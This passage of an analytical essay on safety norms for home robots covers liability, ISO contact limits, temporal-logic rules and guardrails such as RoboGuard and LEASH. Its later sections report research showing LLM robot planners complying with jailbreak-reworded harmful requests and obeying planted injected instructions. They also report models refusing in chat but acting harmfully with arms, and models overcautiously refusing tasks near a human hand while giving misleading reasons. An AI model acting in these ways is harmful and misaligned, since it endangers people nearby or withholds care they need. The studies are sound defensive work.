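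Chinese industry has also begun to set out expectations in advance. *Calls for ethical home robot boundaries* (China Daily, 2026) describes an initiative that two industry bodies issued in July for humanoid robots sold as emotional companions. The initiative urges companies to use technology for good, and industry experts and regulators have called for clear ethical boundaries. The issue had become pressing because UBTech Robotics had taken more than 13,361 pre-orders for a new line of companion robots, over ten times its full-size humanoid sales for all of 2025. An initiative like this can reach makers before anyone is hurt, but it is not binding, and "technology for good" is far too vague to guide how a robot moves through a hallway.

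### The case for relying on liability

A major advantage of liability over written norms is that nobody has to foresee the accident. The norm for the walking frame covers one object in one flat. The same flat contains a hearing aid, a stair gate, an oxygen cylinder and hundreds of other things that a robot could put in the wrong place, and other flats contain different things. A court can apply a general standard, such as reasonable care, to any of them after hearing what happened.

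Liability also puts the cost of injuries on the companies that know the most about the robots. A maker that pays for every broken hip its robots cause has a reason to find out how the falls happen and to choose the cheapest fix, which a regulator might never have thought of. Insurers add to the pressure by charging more to cover accident-prone models.

Rules that apply before sale cost money even when the product is harmless. The industry association DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026) estimates that assessing machinery under both the AI Act and the existing machinery rules would have cost a typical small or medium-sized firm up to €600,000 extra in the first year. That figure may be too high, since the association represents companies that would have had to pay, but a small robot maker could struggle with costs of that order.

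Liability has political support too. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports on a debate in the European Parliament in October. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member, compared harmful AI to a phone charger that explodes at home, for which people hold the manufacturer liable. She and the Socialists want a new liability law, while the centre-right member Arba Kokalari said that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. Van Sparrentak's comparison works well for a robot that catches fire, but less well for one that puts an undamaged frame in an ordinary cupboard, because the danger then comes from what the frame means to one resident.

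### Liability compared with norms set beforehand

The argument from incentives assumes that makers pay for the harm their robots do. Let H be the yearly harm that a precaution would prevent, C the yearly cost of the precaution, and s the share of that harm the maker pays for. The precaution is worth taking whenever C < H, but a maker that considers only its own costs takes it only if C < sH.

As an invented example, suppose a maker has 100,000 robots in use, and each year they cause 50 falls by moving walking aids, with an average loss of €40,000 per fall. H is then €2 million. If teaching the robots to leave walking aids alone costs €1 million a year, the maker should do it. But if only a quarter of the victims obtain compensation, the maker pays €500,000 for the falls and saves money by doing nothing. A low value of s is plausible for home-care robots, since many of their users are old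 or ill, and a resident who falls may not know that the robot had moved anything.

For small harms, s is close to zero. Nobody sues over a €6 mug, even though the new directive dropped the €500 threshold. If each of the 100,000 robots breaks two such mugs a year, the total loss is €1.2 million, but at €12 per robot no one has a reason to go to court. A consumer group might be able to combine the claims, but it would first have to notice the pattern. Some small harms have no price, such as being woken every morning by a robot vacuuming outside the bedroom.

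Lawsuits are also slow. The Reynolds damaged the dock in 1905, and the final ruling came in 1910. Hamidi sent his last email in September 1998 and won in June 2003. A judgment can guide later robots, but the planner has to decide what to do with the frame before any court rules. It can follow a rule like "do not move the frame from where the resident left it" more easily than "take reasonable care", which gives it very little guidance.

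Money is also a poor remedy for some injuries. An elderly resident who breaks a hip may never walk independently again, and compensation can't change that. A specific norm to prevent such an injury makes sense when the danger is easy to foresee and the norm costs almost nothing. The walking frame case meets both conditions. DIGITALEUROPE's figure is a weak objection here because it concerns duplicate assessments of whole machines, which cost far more than adding a line to a robot's instructions.

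Even with written norms, liability is necessary to deal with accidents that nobody foresaw and to get an injured resident's medical bills paid. Breach of a clear norm would also be useful evidence that a robot was defective or its operator careless. Compliance should count in a company's favour but not be a complete defence, or makers would have little reason to look for dangers that the norms don't cover.

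The law helps least with harmless intrusions, because a court would see no loss to compensate. People rely instead on social pressure to stop their neighbours from borrowing ladders without asking. Sarathy and colleagues point out that communities punish breaches of norms socially, with anything from mild scoffing to banishment. A person who took the ladder would risk an awkward conversation and would probably ask next time. The robot feels no embarrassment, and the neighbour may never learn that it took the ladder. Unless someone gives it a rule about borrowing, it will probably take the ladder again when the next bulb fails.

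## Norms written as limits and formulas

For years, engineers have written exact rules for robots that operate near people, mostly for factories. Some are precise enough that two inspectors with the same instruments should reach the same verdict, as a specified action norm requires.

### Force and pressure limits

The main standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers the whole installation, including the tool, the workpiece and the machinery around it. The detailed rules for people and robots sharing a workspace were in a separate document, ISO/TS 15066, until ISO (2025) moved most of them into Part 2.

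The revised standard drops the term "collaborative robot". In the introduction to Part 1, ISO (2025) explains that engineers can validate only a particular application as collaborative. Roberta Nelson Shea of the robot maker Universal Robots illustrates the reason in Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification*, where she asks whether an arm too weak to hurt anyone is still acceptable when it is handling a knife.

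If an application allows a robot to touch a person, engineers limit how hard it may press on each part of the body. *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), from Germany's statutory accident insurers (DGUV), lists limits that ISO/TS 15066 also adopted. The table shows some of them.

| Body region | Force limit when clamped | Pressure limit when clamped | Force limit in a brief bump |
|---|---|---|---|
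| Face | 65 N | 110 N/cm² | No higher limit |
| Chest | 140 N | 120–170 N/cm² | 280 N |
| Abdomen | 110 N | 140 N/cm² | 220 N |
| Lower arm and wrist | 160 N | 180–190 N/cm² | 320 N |
| Hand and fingers | 140 N | 190–300 N/cm² | 280 N |
| Thigh and knee | 220 N | 220–250 N/cm² | 440 N |

Clamping means that the robot traps part of the body and keeps pressing. In a bump the person can move away, so the limits double, except for the head, where the design should prevent any contact. The robot must stay within both the force limit and the pressure limit. A robot that presses on a forearm with 160 N through a pad of one square centimetre passes, because the pressure is 160 N/cm². If it presses equally hard through an edge of half a square centimetre, it fails because the pressure rises to 320 N/cm².

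Inspectors check the limits with a device that contains a spring about as stiff as the body part, such as 40 N/mm for the lower arm. For a well-planned factory robot, a few measurements at likely points of contact may be enough. A home robot's planner generates new movements every day, so a few measurements would be much less informative.

The limits also suit factory workers better than the resident. The pressure limits come from a study in which 100 people reported when pressure began to hurt. Each limit is the third quartile of the answers, so about three-quarters of the participants felt pain at or below it. The force limits come from a review of 180 publications and are meant to prevent even minor injuries. But 160 N is roughly the weight of 16 kg, and a frail resident could well bruise if a robot held their wrist that hard. A bump of 280 N to the chest could also knock over someone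 who walks with a frame. DGUV says the robot must not knock the operator over, but sets no separate force limit for this.

A care robot would need lower limits but could use the same method. Force and pressure describe how an act is done, and inspectors can measure both with instruments. But Part 2 of the revised ISO 10218 treats its contact limits only as guidance, while its annex on separation distance is binding.

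### The protective distance

Under speed and separation monitoring, the robot has to stop before a person can touch any moving part that could hurt them. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) quotes the definition of the protective separation distance, which is the shortest distance the rules allow between a person and a hazardous moving part. The formula is:

S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

Suppose the home-care robot is rolling towards the resident at 0.5 m/s, the top speed allowed by the walking-frame norm. The formula normally assumes that a person walks at 1.6 m/s. For illustration, suppose also that the robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.3 seconds to stop. The allowances in the last three rows are also invented.

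| Term | What it covers | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| S_h | The person's movement while the robot reacts and stops | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.640 m |
| S_r | The robot's movement before it starts to brake | 0.5 × 0.1 | 0.050 m |
| S_s | The robot's movement while braking, at half its speed on average | 0.25 × 0.3 | 0.075 m |
| C | How far a hand or other body part can intrude before the sensors detect it | Allowance | 0.100 m |
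| Z_d | Error in the person's measured position | Allowance | 0.050 m |
| Z_r | Error in the robot's measured position | Allowance | 0.010 m |
| S_p | Protective distance | Sum | 0.925 m |

The robot therefore has to start stopping when the resident is about 93 cm away. This is plausible, since *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022) calculates about 80 cm for a small factory arm with the same two speeds. But in a hallway about a metre wide, the robot could not roll past the resident at half a metre per second.

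Most of the distance comes from the person's assumed speed. If the designer assumed the resident walks at 0.5 m/s with the frame, the distance would fall to 48.5 cm. But the nurse walks faster, so the robot would have to recognise who is coming before using the shorter distance.

Slowing down also helps, because a slower robot stops sooner. *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022) rearranges the formula to give the highest permitted speed at any distance. With the hallway numbers and the same braking strength, the robot may travel at 0.25 m/s when the resident is 60 cm away and at about 0.07 m/s at 40 cm, and it must be stationary at 32 cm.

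*Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a simpler method that factories often use. A laser scanner monitors a protective field around the robot and a larger warning field around that. The robot slows steadily as a person crosses the warning field and stops when they enter the protective field. If the protective field ends at 0.9 m and the warning field at 1.9 m, a robot that normally moves at 0.5 m/s slows to 0.25 m/s by the time the person is 1.4 m away.

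A slow planner cannot do this job, because a reaction time of five seconds would make the protective distance in the hallway about 11 metres. Even for a fast event monitor, the distance has to be based on the worst case. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* points out that the measured values have to cover the software's worst-case running time and possible hardware faults. If a vision model normally detects a person in 0.1 seconds but sometimes takes a second, the distance has to allow for the slower time, which makes it about 2.8 metres.

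A robot that helps the resident out of bed has to touch them, so for that task the designer has to limit the robot's force instead of relying on separation monitoring.

### Care robots and robots on legs

The home-care robot falls outside ISO 10218 because the standard is for workplaces with working adults, and Part 2 excludes healthcare, consumer products for household use, and lifting or transporting people. A designer should start from ISO 13482, the safety standard for personal-care robots, but this does not make the factory limits right for a frail person. DGUV explicitly excludes household, service and medical robots from its guidance.

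Norms for robots that balance on legs are less settled. IEEE (2025), the engineers' association, reports that most robot standards assume a machine that is fixed in place or stable when it stands still. A factory arm can become safe by cutting power to its motors, but a humanoid that loses power may fall on someone nearby. heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* describes one solution. When someone presses the emergency stop, the robot keeps its actuators powered until it can stop gently without falling over.

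ISO 25785-1, a standard for industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced, was still a committee draft in June 2026. According to *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* by Novanta, whose staff take part in the drafting, work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, so the standard is unlikely to be ready before mid-2028. The draft excludes homes and refers readers to other standards, such as ISO 13482, for mobile robots outside industry.

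In September 2026, the American company Agility unveiled Digit 5, a humanoid for factories and warehouses that can work near people without the walls earlier versions required. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that Digit 5 uses new sensors and AI algorithms to detect people nearby, and can stop or sit down to avoid a collision. The robot also gives visible and audible warnings before it moves, and a software safety system controls its response in real time.

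The safety claim therefore rests on Agility's own design, because there is no finished humanoid standard to certify it against. Agility's system for detecting people uses a safety platform from the chipmaker NVIDIA. Humanoid.guide's *NVIDIA Halos safety platform adds Agility Digit as first adopter* reports that Agility will have its software and computing evaluated against general standards such as IEC 61508 and ISO 13849. Those evaluations could show that the detection system is reliable, but they would not determine how a legged robot should behave beside a person.

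Evidence from actual use is only starting to arrive. eWeek's *Digit v5 Humanoid Robot Targets 20-Hour Workdays With Rapid Charging* says the first units were due to reach customers in December 2026, with wider deployment to follow once Agility has gathered operational and safety data. Daniel Diez, Agility's chief business officer, thinks robots will reach homes by way of industrial use. That could take a long time, because homes are harder for robots to work in. *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* (Koetsier, 2026) reports a warning from Erikk Cass of the data company iMerit that a home contains children, pets, clutter, changing light and half-hidden objects.

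### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function is a way of building a limit into the robot's movements, so that the robot slows down before it reaches the limit. The designer chooses a function h(x) of the current state x, which includes the positions of the robot and the people around it. The function is positive when the state is safe, zero at the boundary and negative beyond it. The robot may carry out a command u only if

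ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α h(x)

where ḣ is the rate at which h would change under that command and α is a positive constant. Well inside the safe region, h may fall quickly. At the boundary it may not fall at all. A robot that starts in the safe region therefore stays there, as long as it always has a permitted command available and carries it out accurately.

Suppose the resident is standing still, d metres in front of the robot, and the robot has to stay at least 0.9 m away. Then h = d − 0.9, and rolling forward at speed v reduces h at the rate v, so the inequality becomes:

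v ≤ α(d − 0.9)

If α is 1 per second, the robot may travel at up to 0.5 m/s when the resident is 1.4 m away, at up to 0.1 m/s at 1 m, and not at all at 0.9 m. A small program between the planner and the motors can enforce this by replacing any forbidden command with the nearest permitted one. The rule doesn't need to be built into the planner.

If the resident walks towards the robot, their movement also reduces h, and the robot may have to reverse. If there is a wall behind it, the robot may have no permitted command. Designers have to plan for such cases, which are common in narrow hallways.

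*From bits to atoms* proposes to measure how controllable a robot is partly by how often it satisfies these inequalities. That would be useful for distances and speeds, but the walking frame is harder to protect this way. To keep the frame close, a designer might set h to one metre minus the distance between the frame and the resident. If the resident leaves the frame beside the bedroom door and lies down three metres away, h is negative. The inequality then requires h to rise, so the robot has to fetch the frame, although the norm is to leave it where the resident put it. Following the norm depends on knowing who moved the frame and whether the resident agreed, but h measures only distance.

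### Translating a clause into temporal logic

Temporal logic can express such conditions. It adds operators for time to the ordinary "and", "or", "not" and "if". The two most useful here are G, which means "at every moment from now on", and F, which means "now or at some later moment".

The walking-frame norm implies that the robot must never leave the frame out of the resident's reach. Let r be true whenever the resident can get to the frame without help. The simplest translation is:

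G r

This is too strict, because the robot would breach it if the resident left the frame in the kitchen and went to bed holding on to the furniture. Let m be true if the robot has moved the frame since the resident last put it down. A fairer version is "if the robot has moved the frame, the resident can reach it":

G (m → r)

This still forbids the robot to carry the frame out of reach for even a few seconds, for example to vacuum with the resident's permission. The word "leave" in the clause suggests that a short absence is acceptable. One could try to allow it by requiring only that the frame comes back eventually:

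G ((m ∧ ¬r) → F r)

Here ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". The robot could satisfy this formula by returning the frame next month. An auditor could never prove a breach from a log that ends today either, because the frame might still come back tomorrow. The formula needs a deadline, which timed versions of temporal logic provide. It also needs an exception for a resident who wants the frame out of the way while guests are visiting. Let p be true if the resident has asked for the frame to stay out of reach:

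G ((m ∧ ¬r ∧ ¬p) → F≤30 s r)

In words, if the robot moves the frame out of the resident's reach without being asked, it must bring the frame back within reach in 30 seconds. A robot complies if it returns the frame after 22 seconds, but not if it stores it in the cupboard for the afternoon. Thirty seconds may be too long for a resident who is about to stand up, but an occupational therapist can see the number and change it. The ban on moving the frame without permission needs a separate formula.

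### RoboGuard

Writing a formula by hand for every object in every flat would be impractical. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, a system that uses a language model to write the formulas while the robot operates. RoboGuard is a guardrail, a component that reviews a proposed action before the robot carries it out and can block it.

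A designer gives RoboGuard a few rules in ordinary language and a description of what the robot can do. The experiments used three rules, which required the robot to respect privacy, not harm anyone physically and avoid potentially hazardous areas. While the robot works, it builds a map of the places and objects it has found and the routes between them. A language model takes the rules and the map, reasons through each rule and writes temporal-logic formulas that apply the rules to the current surroundings. The model never receives the user's instructions, so a malicious user cannot use them to make it ignore the rules.

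Software that uses no language model then checks the planner's proposal against the formulas. It converts the formulas into a diagram of states, marks some states as safe, and follows the proposed steps through the diagram. If the plan ends in a safe state, the robot may carry it out. Otherwise, RoboGuard replaces the plan with one that satisfies the formulas.

The researchers tested RoboGuard with a planner based on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and 70 harmful requests, such as blocking an emergency exit or colliding with a person. They ran each request in three simulated settings. The planner refused almost every time when they asked directly, but it complied with up to 92.3% of the requests when they worded them to get around its safeguards. RoboGuard reduced this to 2.3%. Even when an attacker could see RoboGuard's map and formulas, only 5.2% of attempts succeeded. RoboGuard blocked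 none of the harmless tasks.

On a real wheeled robot, the unguarded planner complied with all 35 harmful requests worded in this way, but with RoboGuard it complied with none. In one trial, the instruction was to find a person and collide with them. The map contained no people at first, so RoboGuard let the robot explore. Once the robot found someone, RoboGuard wrote a new formula that stopped the robot from driving into them.

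Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the comparison step always produces a plan that satisfies the formulas. The proof does not establish that the formulas are right, and the failures in the tests came from formulas that the language model had missed or got wrong. To write the right formulas, the model sometimes had to recognise that an object such as a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool. Without step-by-step reasoning, the share of successful attacks in the office setting rose from 4.3% to 12.8%.

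These are good results, but they mostly come from deliberately harmful requests about where a robot drives and what it looks for. "Clear the hallway" is an innocent request, and moving the walking frame doesn't obviously break any of the three rules. RoboGuard would have to infer from "do not harm anyone" that putting the frame in a cupboard is dangerous. A fourth rule about walking aids would make that inference much easier.

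A good plan can also go wrong while the robot is carrying it out. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) compared several safeguards in 1,000 simulated trials. A check in the style of RoboGuard blocked forbidden actions beforehand as well as the other safeguards did, but it detected none of the violations that arose during execution. The paper's own system, which keeps monitoring the robot as it works, detected 61.3% of them. In the hallway, a guardrail might rightly approve moving the box and then do nothing when the box's strap catches the frame and drags it along.

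### Conditions that sensors cannot easily detect

The basic conditions in a formula, such as "the resident can reach the frame", are its predicates. The logic treats each one as true or false, but the robot has to use its sensors to determine which. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that RoboGuard depends on an accurate map and could fail badly without one.

Some predicates are close to what a sensor measures. A laser scanner can determine whether a person is within 93 cm, with an error that the engineer can look up and add to the formula. "Within reach" is much less directly measurable because it depends on how far the frame is from the bed, whether a chair is in the way, and how well the resident can stand today. A camera could measure the first two, but the third may change from morning to evening.

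"Belongs to" is even harder. Like Baxter, the robot can only estimate who owns a ladder, so a designer has to choose how certain the robot must be before the formula treats "belongs to the neighbour" as true. The designer has to make the same choice for consent.

Errors accumulate when a formula has several predicates. If the robot judges m, r and p correctly 95% of the time each, and the errors are independent, it gets all three right in about 86% of cases (0.95³). In some of the other 14% or so, the software can permit the wrong act even though it applies the formula perfectly.

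Even with perfect sensors, a formula covers only the harms someone has written into it. While clearing the kitchen table, the robot might put the resident's phone in the washing-up bowl with the cups. It would ruin the phone even if it stayed within every limit on force, speed and separation. Avoiding this mistake falls under semantic safety, which depends on what objects and acts mean.

A designer can easily write "the phone is never in water" in temporal logic. The difficulty is the number of such formulas. A flat with 300 objects and 20 places where something could go wrong has 6,000 combinations of object and place, most of them harmless. A general rule, such as "no electrical device is ever in water", covers many at once, but the robot has to classify a hearing aid as an electrical device. It also has to allow for exceptions, since many electric toothbrushes are meant to be rinsed under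 the tap.

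## Norms written in words for a model to follow

Exceptions such as the rinsable toothbrush are easier to handle in ordinary language. A designer can write "keep electrical devices out of water unless they are made for it" and leave the model to judge which devices qualify from what it has read about them. A robot constitution is a list of such rules that a model reads when it chooses or judges a robot's actions. It can cover far more situations than a set of formulas, but the model has to interpret each rule correctly every time.

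### From a written rule to a blocked action

Suppose the home-care robot's designer writes the rule "Keep a walking aid where its user can reach it". The simplest way to apply it is to add it to the planner's prompt, the text the model receives before each decision. When the daughter tells the robot to clear the hallway, the planner processes her instruction, the rule and the camera images together. Ideally, it proposes to move only the box and the shoes.

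Some systems add a second model to review the planner's proposals. If the planner still proposes carrying the frame to the cupboard, ordinary software holds the command and sends the proposal to the reviewer, along with the rules and the current images. The reviewer returns a verdict or a score, and the software then either sends the command towards the actuators or blocks it and prompts the planner for another plan.

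RoboGuard also starts from rules in ordinary language but turns them into formulas that software can check exactly. Without that step, the verdict depends on whether the reviewer recognises the frame, knows what it is for and realises that the resident can't walk to the cupboard without it.

### Early constitutions

In 2024, Google DeepMind used a constitution in AutoRT, a system in which language models generated tasks for a fleet of office robots to gather training data. A language model checked each task against written rules before a robot attempted it. Some rules echoed Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, such as the law against injuring a human being. Others excluded whole classes of task, including any that involved people, animals, sharp objects or electrical appliances. These bans are easy to apply and made sense for collecting data in an office, but a home-care robot that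 followed them could not help a resident out of bed.

Sermanet and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, looked for rules that make finer distinctions in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025). They had models write rules from data that included hospital injury reports, then amend the rules to add nuance. They also released the first ASIMOV benchmark, which measures how well a model's judgments of whether instructions are desirable match people's. For one part of it, according to TensorFlow's dataset catalogue, people took photographs and wrote instructions that a model can judge only by looking at the photograph. With the best generated constitution, the model agreed with people 84.3% of the time, more often than with human-written rules or no rules.

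In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, another study from that period, Hundt, Azeem and colleagues (2025) asked language models whether a robot should carry out various harmful instructions. The models accepted some of them, including instructions to take away a person's mobility aid, which is very close to the hallway case. Those models are old now. But the study's instruction mentioned the mobility aid, whereas the daughter mentions only the hallway, so the robot's planner also has to notice the frame for itself.

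### Rules about the robot's own limits

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduced ASIMOV-2.0, which tests, among other things, whether a model can apply a written rule to an image. This test pairs 164 generated images with rules about a robot's body or task. For example, one robot can lift at most 10 kg with one arm and 20 kg with both. The model has to point to the objects the robot may handle, and pointing to a forbidden object counts as a violation.

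The September 2025 models broke the rule in 38.6% to 75% of cases. They had particular trouble with grippers. One rule forbade lifting any object whose off-centre weight would make it swing out of a simple clamp. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 all chose an unsafe place to grip the object in the picture.

Given short descriptions of risky situations, the same three models identified the most likely type of injury with an average accuracy of 92.3%. They were worse at judging whether a proposed action would make an injury more or less likely, with a best score of 74%. Similarly, the planners in EAPrivacy could identify an acceptable action and still fail to plan one.

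Part of the problem may have been a lack of practice. Jindal and colleagues trained a Gemini robotics model on just 200 examples that required it to list every object in the image and mark each one as allowed or forbidden before answering. Its violation rate fell below that of every major model they had tested.

Google's newer planner, Gemini Robotics ER 2, came out in July 2026. Hansen and Xu report that it follows safety instructions and detects people nearby better than its predecessor and other frontier models. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, introduced another benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests how well the planner supervises the model that moves the robot. It measures whether the planner refuses unsafe calls to that model, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when it is unsure. According to *Envisioning Agentic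 Robotics*, the benchmark also covers decisions to stop or continue.

Google uses other safeguards besides the planner's judgement. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares its semantic, physical and operational safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that another slice may cover. The model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), also tells users not to use Google's robotics models for safety-critical work, such as healthcare. Using this planner to help frail people out of bed would be hard to reconcile with those terms.

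### Refusals in chat and refusals with an arm

Safety training already leads chatbots to refuse many dangerous requests. If those refusals carried over to robots, most written rules might be unnecessary. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do. They gave seven frontier models five harmful tasks, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner or a lithium power bank in water. They kept the models and objects the same and varied only the way the models responded.

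| How the model responds | Share refused |
|---|---|
| Writes instructions for a user | 73% |
| Writes its own plan, having been told that it controls a robot | 84% |
| Writes a program for a simulated robot | 25% |
| Sees camera images and commands the simulated gripper's position | 19% |
| Does the same with a list naming the objects | 18% |
| Commands the simulated robot's joint angles | 19% |

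The result held on a physical robot with two arms. Six models that commanded the gripper's position refused 18% of 612 trials. When three of them commanded joint angles, they refused 41% of 252 trials. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused every request in text but none of its trials on the robot.

Ignorance of the hazard explains only some of this. When the models wrote plans from a list of the objects, they refused to put the power bank in water in 68 of 70 samples, but they never refused when they had the same list and controlled a gripper. In the 174 runs where a model complied with the burner task, it never mentioned pressure, explosion or flammability, although the same models cite these hazards in text. When asked to combine two cleaning products that are dangerous together, Claude Fable 5.1 read both labels in 21 of 22 gripper trials and still tried to pour in 18 of those 21.

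Some refusals were also for reasons that would not generalise. One task was to stab "the thing that's not the bread", which was a baby doll. About half of the refusals before the robot moved were on the grounds that the doll might be a real infant. The models also rarely refused once they had begun a task. Only 12 of 214 refusals on the physical robot came mid-task, and in 11 of those the warning sign had been visible in the first image. A constitution that the planner reads only at the start could fail in the same way.

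Each task in this study had only one wording, so the exact percentages may not hold for other wordings. Sun and colleagues point out that the problem could also be worse than measured, because models may refuse more often when they detect signs of a test than they would in ordinary use.

### Coding agents with robot arms

A coding agent writes and runs programs, and usually has access to files, email and the web. Connecting one to a robot arm takes little extra work. In *When Coding Agents Get Arms*, Sun and Zhang (2026) gave three OpenAI models 36 simulated tasks through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Some tasks were innocent requests that the surroundings made dangerous, such as turning on a switch that powers a soldering iron lying on a wooden desk. In others, the user intended harm, or a third party had planted instructions in material that the agent read while working.

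No model refused a task or asked for confirmation in any of the recorded runs. The agents reached an unsafe outcome in 72.22% to 94.29% of runs, depending on the model and how much reasoning it did. In the remaining runs, they attempted the task and avoided harm only because they lacked the skill to complete it. GPT-6 Astra's unsafe rate rose from 72.22% at low reasoning effort to 94.29% at high effort, partly because it completed more of what it started. Planted instructions succeeded in more than 80% of attempts in every setting.

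Sun and Zhang repeated five tasks once each on a physical arm, and Astra reached the harmful outcome in all five. In one, the agent was told to wipe a green object with a cloth. The object was a bare computer memory module and the tissue was visibly wet, but the agent rubbed the module with it. "Clear the hallway" is a similar request because the danger comes from something in the room that the instruction does not mention.

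### RoboRisk

In the hallway, the robot should move the box and leave the frame, which is neither full obedience nor refusal. *EmbodiSafety* (2026) argues that tests with only two possible answers, accept and refuse, can't fully assess how a robot responds to risk. In *LEASH*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built RoboRisk, a broader benchmark with five categories, 92 simulated tasks and 13 tasks on a physical robot arm.

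| Category | Simulated tasks | Physical tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing a harmful task | 29 | 3 | The user wants a phone put into a bowl of water |
| Repairing a plan | 21 | 4 | A laptop lies on the direct route for a cup of water |
| Hazards during execution | 15 | 2 | A cat jumps into the basket while the robot is lifting a dumbbell towards it |
| Injection | 12 | 2 | A note or screen in the scene carries an instruction that the user never gave |
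| Memory | 15 | 2 | The user mentions a pear allergy, then asks for a pear |

The harm rate is the share of runs with harm. Harm includes danger as well as damage, so a robot that carries a knife over someone's hand counts as causing harm even if it doesn't drop the knife. The safe success rate counts the runs in which the robot stayed safe and also did what it should have done. A person reviewed every run. The simulated tasks are variations on 19 basic situations with different objects, so they are less varied than you would expect from their number.

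Without any added safeguard, the six models' harm rates ranged from 9.06% (Gemini 4 Argon in simulation) to 76.92% (Grok 4.7 on the physical robot). Repairing a plan was the hardest category for the stronger models. GPT-6 Astra caused harm in 31.75% of simulated plan-repair runs, for instance by carrying a cup over something that had to stay dry, but in none of the injection or memory runs.

Astra also caused no harm in the three refusal tasks on the physical robot, one of which was to put a power bank in water. Models almost never refused a similar task in the tests by Sun and colleagues. The two sets of tests used different wording and different software around the model, so neither refusal rate is a fixed property of the model.

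### Three gates and a shared policy

Zhu and colleagues also built a guardrail called LEASH, which combines a written safety policy of 13 rules with three gates. Each gate has to approve before the robot may continue. The planner and the gates read the same policy.

The task gate checks the user's instruction and the camera images before planning starts, and can end the task. The action gate checks each action the planner proposes. The commit gate pauses a longer movement just before the robot opens its gripper or pours something, because a spot that was clear at the start may not be clear anymore. If the action gate or the commit gate rejects a step, the planner has to find another way or stop.

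A fast decision model called Jev operates the gates. It answers a fixed question with a safety score between 0 and 1 and does not give reasons. The task and action gates allow anything that scores above 0.5. The commit gate requires only 0.3, although it covers the operations that are hardest to undo.

| Model | Harm rate in simulation, without and with LEASH | Harm rate on the physical robot, without and with LEASH |
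|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.23% → 0% | 15.38% → 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.48% → 1.45% | 38.46% → 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61.23% → 12.68% | Not tested |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Not tested | 23.08% → 0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.06% → 5.80% | 15.38% → 0% |
| Grok 4.7 | Not tested | 76.92% → 38.46% |

The simulated figures come from 276 runs each and the physical ones from only 13, so the zeros in the last column are much weaker evidence, but harm fell in every comparison. The two models with the highest remaining harm rates, Grok 4.7 and GPT-6 Luna, had problems that written rules can't fix. Grok struck the table and a camera, and Luna moved the arm so unpredictably in early trials that the researchers did not run it on the physical robot.

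For Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, the safeguard lengthened the average simulated run only slightly, from 245 to 249 seconds, and the gates cost about half a cent of the 79-cent total per run. But a call to Jev takes 1.5 to 2 seconds, which is too slow to protect someone who walks into the robot's path, so the robot would still need a faster event monitor.

LEASH mostly preserved task completion too. Astra's overall safe success rate in simulation rose slightly, from 78.99% to 80.80%. In the memory tasks, however, the rate fell from 66.67% to 48.89% for Astra and from 62.22% to 48.89% for GPT-6.1 Sol. Neither model had caused any harm in those tasks without LEASH, so the safeguard made them less useful there without making them safer.

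The written policy may have mattered at least as much as the gates. In simulation, the task gate blocked only about half of the harmful goals, and Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, which had been given the policy, refused the rest. The comparison runs had neither policy nor gates, so the effect of the policy alone is unknown. The policy also depends on the planner following it. Gemini 4 Argon sometimes appeared to ignore it, which accounts for part of the harm that model still caused.

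### Excess caution around people

Two of the physical tasks used a mannequin's hand in place of a person's. In one, the robot had to move a cleaver around the hand, and in the other it had to put a small knife down close to the hand. Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon never completed either task, with or without LEASH. In most trials they didn't start the required movement. Astra had safely completed 30 of 36 similar runs in simulation.

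The models' stated reasons were camera accuracy and calibration. But when the researchers replaced the mannequin's arm with a phone or a power strip, without changing the cameras, the models began at once. Zhu and colleagues call this the Human-Presence Gap and suspect that safety rules built into the models make them too cautious near people.

Caution is sensible when a robot handles a cleaver, but it would be a serious fault if it kept a home-care robot from holding a resident's arm, because the resident might then be unable to get out of bed. RoboRisk would record that outcome as safe but incomplete. In a smaller set of simulated tasks, a commercial robot-control service called the Dream API caused no harm but succeeded safely in only 28.2% of runs. It refused to put a plate on a placemat after the user had mentioned a peanut allergy. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* therefore recommends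 reporting excessive refusal separately from safe completion.

### The policy compared with an action norm

The policy that the planner and the gates share is one of the most detailed robot constitutions so far. Its first rule begins "Follow the trusted user's task under this policy", and another requires the robot to "respect stated medication limits, prior administrations, and known allergies". The policy covers some of the eight parts of an action norm more fully than others.

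| Part of an action norm | What the policy provides |
|---|---|
| Actor | Always the robot, whatever it was built for |
| Act | Detailed rules on carrying, releasing, pouring, heating and handing over |
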